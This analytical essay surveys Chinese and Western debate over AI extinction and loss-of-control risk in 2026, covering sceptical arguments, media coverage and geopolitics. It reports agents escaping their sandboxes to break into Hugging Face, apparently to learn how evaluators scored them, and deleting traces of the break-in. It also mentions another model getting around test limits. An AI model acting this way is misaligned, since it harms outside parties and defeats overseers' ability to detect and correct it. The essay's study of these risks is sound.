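*AI 智能体失控风险* (方, 2026) discusses incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that year, in which agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the real internet. The most notorious was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. Even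 this modest motive, combined with skill at hacking, was enough to produce an attack on another company.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thinks the debate about AI and human survival has slid too far into science fiction, according to *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. He sees the break-in as essentially an agent carrying out a cybersecurity task inside a sandbox that wasn't secure enough.

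He has a point, since the agents were hacking as part of a hacking test. The episode gives little reason to think that machines want to rise up against their makers. But it is decent evidence that they don't always stay within the uses people choose for them, because OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target. Sandboxes will sometimes be badly built, and a tool that escapes whenever its sandbox is weak is at least a small example of loss of control.

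Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, puts the sceptical view better. He rejects the idea of the evil machine but still worries about AI agents. He told the computer congress, as 李 reports, that security people never worry about how wicked an agent is, because they find agents clever but naive and very easy to mislead. An attacker can attack an agent through the databases and tools it relies on. Wei also pointed out that agents take their instructions mainly in natural language, which is ambiguous, so their limits are hard to specify exactly.

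### Is the singularity junk science?

In June 2015 William Wang (王威廉), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, attacked the idea of the "singularity" in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. This is the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence and transform or end human civilisation. In *奇点理论*, Wang (2015) responded to a long popular essay by the American blogger Tim Urban, which had spread widely on WeChat that February. Urban had compared the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god, who might or might not be kind.

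Wang started from the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory as a well-supported explanation of some aspect of nature that brings together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. He concluded that singularity theory isn't a scientific theory because it has no rigorous mathematical statement, no proof, nothing to measure and no experiment to repeat. He added that mainstream AI research had never accepted it and that nobody was doing research on it.

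Much of the rest is about Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicted that humans would merge with machines in 2045 and gain immortality. Wang searched the papers of the main international AI association and found none by Kurzweil. He noted that Kurzweil sold longevity products to his followers and said he took 250 supplement pills a day to live until the singularity.

This criticism of Kurzweil is entertaining and probably fair. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer whom Wang credits with the idea, predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, but superhuman intelligence had not appeared by the end of 2023. Still, a forecast can be worth taking seriously even if it isn't a scientific theory, and nobody has repeatable data on nuclear war either. A person can also worry about losing control of AI without believing in immortality, a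 date in 2045 or any sudden singularity.

Wang also asked whether progress in AI gave people reason to fear for their safety, and answered that there was "absolutely no need to worry". He repeated a professor's joke that robots were nothing to fear because their batteries would be flat in 20 minutes. As evidence, he cited the limits of the technology at the time. Speech recognition failed with children, old people and strong accents. Translation from Chinese into English was poor, which he illustrated with a picture of a shop sign whose English text was a translation server error message. Deep learning had made no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics.

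He was considering whether machines might surpass people within ten years, and his caution has held up well enough, since no machine matched people in every area in mid-2025. His evidence has held up much less well. Computers now translate Chinese competently, and it is hard to complain about a lack of progress in logic now that Alpöge has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and the Lean community has certified it. His "no need to worry" was a judgement about 2015, so it would be a mistake to apply it to 2026.

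Wang's remark about mainstream research is also out of date. By September 2026, leading AI researchers were routinely debating and calculating the risk of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Wang could still fairly object to the calculations. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, as saying that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess".

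Eric Xing, president of a university for AI in Abu Dhabi, makes a similar but stronger argument in *Ignore the doomerists* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine a bicycle that keeps getting faster as its rider trains and adds a motor and lighter materials. Nobody would conclude that it will eventually fly. Growth curves in technology always level off, he says, because of physical laws, limits on energy or the limits of the approach. He thinks people who fear doom make the same mistake repeatedly. They go from chatbots to AGI, then to a superintelligence with emotions, consciousness and the ability to reproduce itself, and finally to one that turns against humanity and cannot be deterred. Each jump needs a breakthrough that he considers probably impossible.

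Xing is right that a long chain of uncertain steps is less likely than any single step in it. As an invented example, if extinction requires four independent steps and each has a one in ten chance, the overall chance is one in ten thousand. If each has a one in two chance, the overall chance is about 6 percent, which is frighteningly high for human extinction. The result therefore depends heavily on probabilities for which nobody has good evidence. The steps also aren't independent, because a human-level machine could help design a better one. And Xing includes steps that aren't necessary, since a machine could be dangerous without emotions or consciousness.

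The bicycle is an odd example for Xing to choose, because the Wright brothers made bicycles for a living before they built an aeroplane. He could reply that flight took a new idea rather than faster pedalling, and his essay does say that AGI would need "major future paradigm disruptions". But laboratories in China and America are working hard to find new ideas.

### Frightening films

The philosopher Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that the public has learned about AI mostly from films and has been misled by them. Xu (2022), in *阐释的偏差*, explains why this would happen even if nobody intended it. A film needs characters the audience can care about, and real AI consists of algorithms and circuits, which can't hold an audience's interest. So film-makers turn the AI into a person, usually in human form, and give it a personality and values. Viewers then attribute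 a soul to it, as people readily do with anything that looks a little like them.

Xu concludes from this that much of the public's panic about AI, and much of its hope, is unnecessary, because people get their ideas about AI largely from films that are wrong about the technology. He is probably right about many film-goers. But a belief that comes from a film can still be true, and scientists who warn about AI give reasons that don't come from films. Yao, for example, argues that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and anyone who wants to show that he is wrong has to answer that argument.

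Xu directly addresses one idea, from the film *I, Robot*, in which a superintelligent computer named VIKI calculates that it must kill some people so that humanity can thrive. He replies that enormous computing power doesn't bring knowledge of everything. To reason about all of society, a machine would need a framework covering every subject, and it would have to get that framework from people, who disagree with one another. Philosophers, for example, haven't settled whether to divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. He therefore thinks no AI can exceed the current limit of human wisdom.

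He also argues that VIKI's reasoning is bad because it treats people as consumers who divide up a fixed stock of resources. It leaves out that people also produce things, that ageing populations shrink, and that people belong to families and nations with interests of their own.

This is a good critique of VIKI, but it gives little reassurance. VIKI is dangerous in the film because she has a crude theory and the power to act on it. If real machines can't obtain a God's-eye view of society, then a machine that acted as though it had one would make terrible mistakes. Xu's argument shows that such an AI would be unwise, but not that it would be harmless. As for the ceiling, a machine that learned mathematics from people has already helped to prove something that no person had proved.

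He is more persuasive on autonomous weapons. People would still decide where an automatic drone flew and what it might attack, he says, and it would belong to some country's army instead of joining other machines against all humanity. The realistic fear is that one country gains too great an advantage over others. But he also finds it hard to imagine that any organisation would want to develop an automatic firing system entirely outside human control. Presumably none would, but people who warn about loss of control are worried about systems that their builders fully intended to control.

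Xu published the article in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. In it, Xu wrote that existing technology could hardly produce software that chatted as freely as the operating system in the film *Her*.

### What happens outside the game

Xu also bases an argument on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. A neural network gave it something like an expert's feel for the whole board, which it used to focus its search on promising sequences of moves. Xu points out that the system couldn't move to a subject unrelated to Go without reprogramming, whereas people carry what they learn from one field to another. Go also has exact rules and an exact definition of winning, and he writes that it is hard to say whether the same methods would work in human activities that lack clear definitions.

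If AI succeeds only where people have specified the task and the measure of success, a machine that is unbeatable in a game might be helpless in politics or war. In a struggle for control of a society, the rules are unclear, opponents change them, and nobody has specified how to measure success. Xu doesn't draw this conclusion, though it is a natural inference.

Language models are a counterexample to part of this argument, since the same model can write a legal letter, debug a program and discuss philosophy without being reprogrammed. But in October 2026 Li Peigen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave some new support for the rest of it. At a manufacturing forum, he described a trial of humanoid robots in a car factory (宋, 2026, *工程院院士李培根*). The robots had helped to load more than 90,000 parts in six months, but their hardware was unreliable and uneven factory lighting interfered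 with their vision. They had also trained in simulation on objects whose friction, springiness and deformation differed from those of the real ones.

Li said software agents, too, adapt poorly to particular situations, and fully autonomous ones aren't ready for most business uses. He thinks reasoning models do well on moderately complex problems but can become unstable on harder ones. He also complained that sellers relabel old automation tools as agents. This fits Epoch's finding that the best models of November 2026 disappointed on open-ended work.

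This counts against a machine takeover in the near future, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, and Li doesn't think it does. He concluded that in high-risk settings companies need to divide work more finely between people and machines and know exactly where a person must stay responsible. A system that works only in the conditions it was made for becomes a hazard when somebody uses it elsewhere, which businesses have strong reasons to try.

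A closed setting can also be very large. Hacking, for example, gives the same quick feedback as a board game, and hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on computers.

### A virus on a screen

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a resignation post that helped to set off what Axios called an online panic about extinction. Xing was one of several researchers who told Business Insider that people were exaggerating. Their main example was a deadly virus, and IT之家 reports the argument in enough detail to set it out:

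1. AI can design a virus on a computer, but a design infects nobody.
2. To make the virus, someone has to assemble the genetic sequence in a laboratory and use a suitable system to produce virus particles.
3. Someone then has to test whether it copies itself, spreads, evades the immune system and stays dangerous. These properties depend on complicated biology that nobody can simply design at a desk.
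4. So there is a wide gap between what AI can do on a computer and harm in the physical world.

The details of the laboratory work come from Anselm Levskaya, a Google research engineer who has built DNA synthesisers and worked on engineering viruses. Xing said that a blueprint is completely different from a virus, because getting from one to the other depends on materials, manufacturing and biological feasibility. He thinks people who equate them are either ignorant or lying to get attention.

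He is surely right about the blueprint. Designs fail, and laboratory work is slow and takes practical skill. This is probably the best of the arguments for calm, because it is based on specific obstacles and gives reasons why they are hard to get past. It also suggests where governments could put defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

How reassuring this is depends on who does the physical work. When AI leaders are asked in private what worries them most, almost all name a killer pathogen that a malicious person makes with AI's help, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which adds that this scenario isn't likely. Such a person could do the physical work and may have a laboratory. The AI would supply some of the missing expertise, which narrows Xing's gap without closing it. But this would be misuse by a person, and the AI would still be a tool.

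The researchers in IT之家's account say that an AI would need access to equipment, money, computer systems or people to act on its own. Companies are now connecting agents to most of these things. Ren Kui of Zhejiang University told the computer congress that agents have moved from exchanging text to acting on their surroundings, and that people already use them as personal assistants and in online marketing and scientific research. An agent with an email account and a budget could hire a contractor who doesn't know what the job is for.

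Xing had anticipated something like this in his 2023 essay. He wrote that AI is mainly digital, so anything it does in the world passes through many more human steps than an experiment in physics or biology, and people can check and control it at each step. Such checks would help, but in the same paragraph he blames the Chernobyl disaster and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on failures of human management. Management could fail with AI too. People also have to recognise that something is wrong before they can stop it, and an AI that deceives them makes that harder.

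Machines' limited ability to act in the physical world is a stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt loss of control. To kill everyone, a machine would have to do something physically drastic. People could lose control without any such act, by letting AI systems run so much of finance, administration and defence that nobody could safely switch them off.

### Keeping a tool a tool

For now, the evidence favours the sceptics. According to *Axios*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning for long periods on its own, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. *Axios* also points to recent agents that acted on their own in harmful ways.

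METR reached a similar judgement about Anthropic in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

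If METR is right, the models of mid-2026 were fairly safe because they weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous. Developers are spending vast sums to make models more capable, which removes that protection. It may therefore be roughly true that machines are still tools, but there is very little support for the claim that they always will be.

Several Chinese engineers seem to think that machines will remain tools only if people keep them that way. Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in early 2026 that large models rely mainly on statistics to produce the most probable output, have no real understanding of the physical world and struggle with practical tasks in industry. But the interview was about how to reduce the risks of agents, and the newspaper ran excerpts under the title *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (China Daily,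 March 2026).

李 records four rules along these lines that a speaker proposed at the computer congress. An AI may plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not acquire more of them, and call on tools but not widen its own permissions. The rules make sense only if agents, unlike ordinary tools, might otherwise do these things. At the same congress Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, said that an agent can't bear legal responsibility, which must fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind it. That gives companies a reason to be careful, but it won't stop an agent that has already escaped their control.

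How far anyone could enforce such rules is partly a mathematical question. *基于可判定性理论的人工智能系统安全风险分类* (2026), a paper in a Chinese computing journal, sorts safety problems into three levels:

- R1 problems are decidable, which means that some procedure always finishes and gives the right answer. Engineers can prove before release that the system is safe in the relevant respect.
- R2 problems are semi-decidable. A procedure will eventually expose a danger if there is one, but it may run forever without clearing a safe system, so people learn of the danger only after the fact.
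- At R3, no procedure is sure to find the danger even after the fact.

Yao's example, the halting problem, illustrates the middle level. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but if it's still running after a year, that doesn't show whether it will ever stop.

The scheme fits real machines only loosely. Every computer has a finite memory, so in principle someone could check everything it might do, but the check could easily take longer than the age of the universe. The paper's practical advice is still sensible. Although it places every safety problem that engineering can solve at R1 and holds that AI has not yet reached R3, it recommends shifting from proving systems safe in advance to supervising them while they run, with isolation, graded permissions, human approval and the ability to undo what a system has done. It also recommends a "civilisation-level"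 kill switch as a last resort, which would work only if people noticed the danger in time and the AI had not found a way around it.

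## Is talk of AI doom a Western story?

People can reject a warning about AI by asking who gains from it, which takes no knowledge of the technology. Chinese critics sometimes say that American companies make grand claims about AI to raise money. Others say that whoever defines the risks of AI gains power over rivals. Some writers also say that the fear is Western and that Asia doesn't share it. Few of the people who make these arguments are AI scientists.

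### Big claims and big money

Among AI scientists in China, Zhu comes closest to the commercial charge. Besides complaining that companies use the term AGI to raise funds, he blames a "Silicon Valley-Wall Street-Washington trio" for the story that AGI is near. In January 2025 he told Yuan how he thinks such a story works:

1. Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't get over.
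2. Investors believe this, and the market value of the American technology giants soars.
3. People and companies elsewhere lose confidence, so they invest cautiously and innovate more slowly.
4. Capital flows to the United States and pays for more research there, which widens the real gap.

In Zhu's view, telling a story about American superiority helps to make it true. That is plausible, though he offered no figures. He also blamed social media accounts that exaggerate the American lead, and wanted China to stop rushing about in response to foreign narratives.

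Zhu was objecting to American boasts about technology, not discussing extinction, and he doesn't seem to have said that warnings of doom are a boast too. Other people have argued that a company warning that its product could kill everyone is also advertising it, because such a machine would have to be very powerful.

*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) brought this argument to Chinese readers from the American site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec, a TechCrunch editor, suspects that companies are showing off, perhaps unintentionally, when they repeatedly disclose that their models have broken through limits. She thinks many of the researchers and executives are sincerely worried, but that investors may now value a company more highly if its software sounds dangerous. Her colleague Sean O'Kane is less sure, because he thinks incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face don't look like polished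 publicity. They suggest to him that the companies might not fully understand their own models.

Anthropic warned investors about "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Thorbecke. The warning is weak evidence that the company is sincere, since companies list remote risks there to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Who gets to define the risk?

Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the most careful version of the geopolitical argument. The center studies policy and does not build AI. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) begins with the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Geoffrey Hinton said that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Scientists and policymakers from China, America and Europe nodded gravely. Yet Dong observes that countries go back to competing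 fiercely after every such conference, and asks why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential.

Dong argues that defining the risk has itself become a contest. The danger of a nuclear weapon is clear from its blast and fallout, and climate change has measurable indicators. But nobody can prove to everyone whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by a superintelligence, so governments and companies can promote the definitions that suit them. American talk of "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley indispensable. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI, which builds on their experience of regulating data. Anthropic promotes "constitutional AI", where it claims special expertise. Dong thinks people now choose a story about risk first and then deduce the technical threats from it.

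To Dong's credit, the list also includes China. Dong writes that China challenges Western dominance with its slogan that AI safety is a global public good.

But a more ordinary explanation is that countries often fail to cooperate even against dangers nobody disputes, because each hopes others will bear the burden or fears a rival will cheat. Dong's own comparisons illustrate this. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads knowing what they could do, and people still burn coal despite decades of solid climate science. The failure of AI diplomacy is therefore very weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

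Dong doesn't claim that the danger is unreal. Dong writes, "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and still wants technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards. But Dong rejects the search for one global agreement, and thinks countries should try different ways of governing AI and learn from one another's results. That seems sensible for problems like biased hiring software, where a bad policy mainly hurts the country that adopts it. It is much less suitable for loss of control, because one country's failed experiment could harm everyone.

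### "Virtually absent in Asia"

In 2023 Asia Times published an essay by Jan Krikke that called the fear of AI "largely a Western phenomenon" and "virtually absent in Asia". Krikke is a journalist who used to report from Japan and later worked as a managing editor in Hong Kong. He didn't quote any Chinese scientists in the essay.

Krikke argued that East Asians see AI as a way to get rid of tedious work and cope with ageing populations, while Western alarm owes a lot to science fiction. He cited no survey. His main example of Western paranoia was the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, but the Chinese AI scientists Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun had signed it. He also wrote, incorrectly, that AI systems "don't make up facts".

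A milder version is more believable. According to Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), warnings of doomsday feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. That probably describes the public mood fairly, since polls find Chinese people unusually hopeful about AI. Kuo begins with another possible reason for calm, that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible.

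The Chinese state could probably do all this faster than most governments. But someone would have to notice the problem first. According to the science writer Fang Zhouzi, OpenAI didn't know about the July break-in until Hugging Face told it, because the AI had deleted the traces of its activity (Fang 2026, *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*). A blackout in China would also not affect copies of the AI running in other countries.

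Chinese regulators don't seem to regard the danger as foreign. Their 2024 framework raised the possibility of AI competing with humans for control, and the 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it began to seek power. According to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website linked this to risks to human survival. Version 3.0, released in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control, as Thorbecke noted. Chinese officials may have picked up some of these ideas from Western researchers, but they have put them into their own policy.

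### How Chinese media told the story

In April 2026 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran an article by the reporter Zhang Jiaxin (2026), *AI末日论*, whose title translates as "AI doomsday: real risk or narrative trap?" Zhang used "narrative trap" to mean that a story about the future might distract people from manipulation, bias, lost jobs and surveillance in the present. This worry is reasonable, but it would apply just as much if the risk of extinction were real.

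The article was fairly balanced, although every expert in it was foreign. It set out the case for worry but corrected a popular, alarming story in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight so that a person would solve an online test for it. Researchers' prompts had led the model to do that. On the sceptical side, Zhang Jiaxin cited a University College London survey of about 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent worried about existential risk.

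The biggest wave of coverage came in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent.

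At first, Chinese outlets mostly just relayed the warnings. 环球网 (2026), the Global Times' website, summarised an Axios report in *美研究员发出“末日警告”*. It mentioned critics who suspected the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and win favourable regulation, and then Axios' reply that alarm inside the companies was growing. 爱范儿's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) listed seven AI insiders who had made alarming statements within four days. By September 11, the business newspaper 第一财经日报 was asking whether this was a doomsday warning or fear marketing (*末日警告还是恐惧营销？*, 2026).

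The argument became much more political on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. He also wanted the United States to hold back Chinese AI, including through tighter controls on advanced chip exports. China's foreign ministry objected two days later, as the Associated Press reported in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The Global Times wrote of a Cold War script. According to Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, state media and nationalist commentators were the loudest Chinese voices in the dispute.

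Some of the reporting made the warnings easier to dismiss. 第一财经日报 dated the feared catastrophe to the end of the century instead of the end of the decade. In *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, published in the Global Times on September 23, Chen Xin (2026) wrote that, according to Coxon, AI developers believed the technology *would* wipe out humanity before 2030. Coxon had written "could", which people can say of something they think unlikely.

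According to the headline of Chen Xin's article, United Nations experts had refuted AI doomsday theory, but their remarks don't refute the claim that AI could kill everyone. Joëlle Barral, who sits on a UN scientific panel and works for Google DeepMind, said that stoking fear doesn't help much. The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said that the truth was subtler than either "everything will be destroyed" or "it doesn't matter". Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, wanted people to distinguish what scientists know about the risks from what they can only reasonably infer, and said that experts still disagree about the inferences.

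Chinese newspapers also imported much of their scepticism. The doubters they quoted that month included TechCrunch's editors, Jensen Huang of the American chip company Nvidia, and Eric Xing in Abu Dhabi. Gary Marcus, an American researcher whom Zhang Jiaxin had quoted in April, told Americans in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they didn't need to worry about extinction by 2030. President Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax. Many Westerners express doubt as well as fear, so the number who express fear doesn't show that it is a Western idea.

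### Who answered in China

Few of the people in China who responded by name that month were AI researchers. Xiang Ligang, who called Amodei's proposals biased and contradictory, is a telecoms commentator. Kwan Yee Ng, who told Lin that the proposals seemed hypocritical from a Chinese point of view, is an analyst at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Chen Yixin, who published an essay on the dangers of AI, is the minister of state security.

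Liu Shaoshan, a director at the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, thought Amodei might be motivated by Anthropic's competition with Chinese open-source models, since cutting Chinese companies off from American technology would protect Anthropic's position. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarises his remarks from the Global Times, also reports that he stressed human control over AI development. His doubts about Amodei's motives don't amount to a denial that AI is dangerous.

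Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run quickly on a chip. He responded in a blog post on September 13, part of which Irene Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He predicted that AI would match or surpass his own work within six months to a year, and he saw two extreme futures for society. One was communism, with much higher living standards. The other resembled the video game Cyberpunk 2077, with a few companies keeping the best AI for themselves and everyone else left with feeble versions.

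Liu said he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is outrageous, but nobody would make it about a technology they thought was hype. Liu expects superhuman AI and is afraid of who will own it. He also described his industry as a cruel arms race among people fixated on destroying themselves, and said he had no choice but to join. This is similar to Coxon's complaint, although Liu's post was about power and livelihoods and Coxon's was about survival.

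Their remedies conflict. Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap so that no company can monopolise it. But if the danger is that AI escapes human control, open release may make that more likely, because people can modify open models and share them with little oversight.

Eric Xu of Huawei was speaking as an executive, but a fuller account in IT之家 of his September remarks makes him sound even less like a sceptic. He pointed out that American developers have more computing power, so perhaps only they know how complex their models are, which suggests they may have seen something the Chinese haven't. Chinese engineers and safety specialists told Lin something similar. They knew about the existential risks but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now, and were more focused on catching up. Many also thought Amodei's proposal was self-serving.

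Huang told an American audience that nobody in China talks about AI doomsday. Zeng had talked about human extinction at a forum in Beijing two months earlier.

### Does it matter who profits?

If a financial interest discredits people who warn about AI, it also discredits most of the people who offer reassurance. On September 10 Huang hinted that companies were stoking fear of AI-powered hacking to sell protection, asking "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" The newsletter writer Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, replies that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centres. A slowdown could cost Huang a lot of money. Huawei also sells AI chips, and DeepSeek gains if the public trusts open models.

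A speaker's motive affects how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous in the way a company describes. The company would certainly issue a warning if the danger were real, but because warnings are good for business, there is a two-thirds chance that it would issue one even if it were not. Hearing the warning should then raise the 10 percent to only about 14 percent. If the speaker instead loses money by speaking out, and is three times as likely to do so if the danger is real, the warning should raise it to 25 percent. The self-interested warning is weaker evidence of danger, but it is still not evidence that AI is safe.

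Coxon is nearer to the second case. He left about two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and said he therefore no longer had a reason to inflate its value (爱范儿). Even so, he was mainly reporting what his colleagues believe, and sincere beliefs about the future can be wrong. Marcus accepts that Coxon was in a good position to know what they believe, but thinks some of his other claims go beyond his expertise.

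Fang repeats a joke by the chief executive of Hugging Face, who thinks people exaggerate the danger even though his own company was the victim of the July attack. He compared listening to AI people describe how dangerous AI is to listening to an air-conditioner salesman talk about global warming. But global warming is real, so the comparison doesn't show that the danger of AI is exaggerated.

Some evidence about AI does not depend on anyone's sales pitch. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and analysed it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got around the limits of a test environment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn in a recent company paper that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy" (Thorbecke). This evidence does not show that AI will kill everyone, but it does show that Americans did not make up failures of control.

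Fang, who isn't an AI researcher, says that people who believe in extinction by superintelligence have seen too much science fiction. But he also thinks that a loss of control could bring a major disaster and is becoming more likely, because companies want AI to improve itself by writing its own code. He never argues that the danger must be fake because the people describing it are American.

The charge fails most clearly against the Chinese scientists who warn of these risks. Yao and Zeng don't need to raise money for Anthropic or help Washington contain China. Zeng runs a safety institute, so he benefits if people take safety seriously, but that doesn't make his warnings an American story.

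### What is left of the charge

Interests do influence which risks get attention. Chen Yixin's essay listed six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). His biggest concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, followed by cyber threats. He didn't mention human extinction (Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). These priorities are roughly what one would expect from a minister whose job is to protect the state. But he also named American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, so he evidently doesn't think American claims about AI are all hype.

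Money also affects who studies the risks. Zhou points out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz's fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Evaluators paid by a company have a reason to judge it leniently, and in September Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, to evaluate its models.

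This is a good argument for independent evaluators, but it doesn't support the idea that money produces warnings of doom. An evaluator paid by Anthropic would be more tempted to call its models safe. Zhou's account also places METR in the network of funders around Anthropic's investors. Yet METR didn't exaggerate the danger or flatter the company when, in October, it judged the current risk low but Anthropic's report inadequate.

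The geopolitical criticism of Amodei is much stronger against his proposal than against his warning that AI may escape control. Someone can share that worry and still see that a slowdown combined with tighter export controls would preserve the American lead. China already suffers from the export controls Amodei supports, as Ng pointed out, so Chinese leaders have little reason to accept such a deal, whatever they think of the danger.

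The distrust may also make it harder for Chinese researchers to take a correct warning seriously. Irene Zhang found that online readers overwhelmingly supported Liu's post, and some called Amodei's talk of risk alarmist. She thinks Chinese technologists, who once felt they shared ideals with their American counterparts, are starting to conclude that only hostility to China drives the Americans. She believes this is a misreading, because Amodei and many others sincerely hold the beliefs they profess.

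## Should development come before worry about catastrophe?

The Chinese engineers who said in September 2026 that they were focused on catching up with America did not need to think AI was harmless. They could simply put something else first. The argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. AI can soon make people richer, healthier and more productive.
2. A company or country that falls behind will pay heavily for it.
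3. Catastrophe is a distant risk, and people can deal with it when it gets closer.
4. So building and applying AI should come first.

The argument depends most on the assumption that people can deal with catastrophe later, but its supporters say surprisingly little about that.

### Applications first

Robin Li (李彦宏) of Baidu has come closest to making the whole argument in public. In May 2023 he told a conference in Tianjin that humanity's greatest danger was stagnation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings, according to China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023). A year later, at a technology fair in Paris, he said AGI was "more than 10 years away" and that he feared AI was "not improving fast enough", NBC Bay Area reported.

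Li went into more detail in a November 2025 interview with Campbell (2026), *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*. He wanted some guardrails, but thought regulators should stay "a half step back" and watch how the technology develops before writing the right rules. He thought earlier rules would be "a speed bump for innovation", because regulators are unlikely to understand the technology better than the people who build it. He also said, "I don't think about AGI a lot." He trains models to solve problems in search, online selling and manufacturing, and he isn't convinced that one model will ever be better than everyone at everything.

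Li is right that regulators often write bad rules for things they don't understand. But he also told Campbell that a year earlier he couldn't have imagined how powerful AI would look now. If the head of Baidu couldn't foresee a year of AI progress, a regulator who deliberately stays behind the technology may get no useful warning.

Li's own robotaxis are also a counterexample. He explained that a self-driving car can't go on a Chinese road until a regulation allows it, whereas in some American states a company can go ahead unless a rule forbids it. The Chinese requirement evidently didn't stop Baidu, which had robotaxis running in about 22 cities around the world.

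Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), a former president of Google China who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, gave a different argument for focusing on other concerns. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times article of June 2017, he called questions about the singularity and about machines controlling people interesting but "not pressing", because they concerned situations that "may not arise for hundreds of years, if ever". He described the AI products of the day as "only tools, not a competing form of intelligence".

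Lee considered unemployment and global imbalance the real threats. He thought more data would improve an AI company's product, and a better product would attract more users, who would supply more data. He therefore expected most of the profits to go to the United States and China, which could tax them to support people who had lost their jobs. Other countries would have no such profits to tax. Lee expected them to depend on whichever power supplied their software, accepting welfare payments in return for letting its companies keep profiting from their people.

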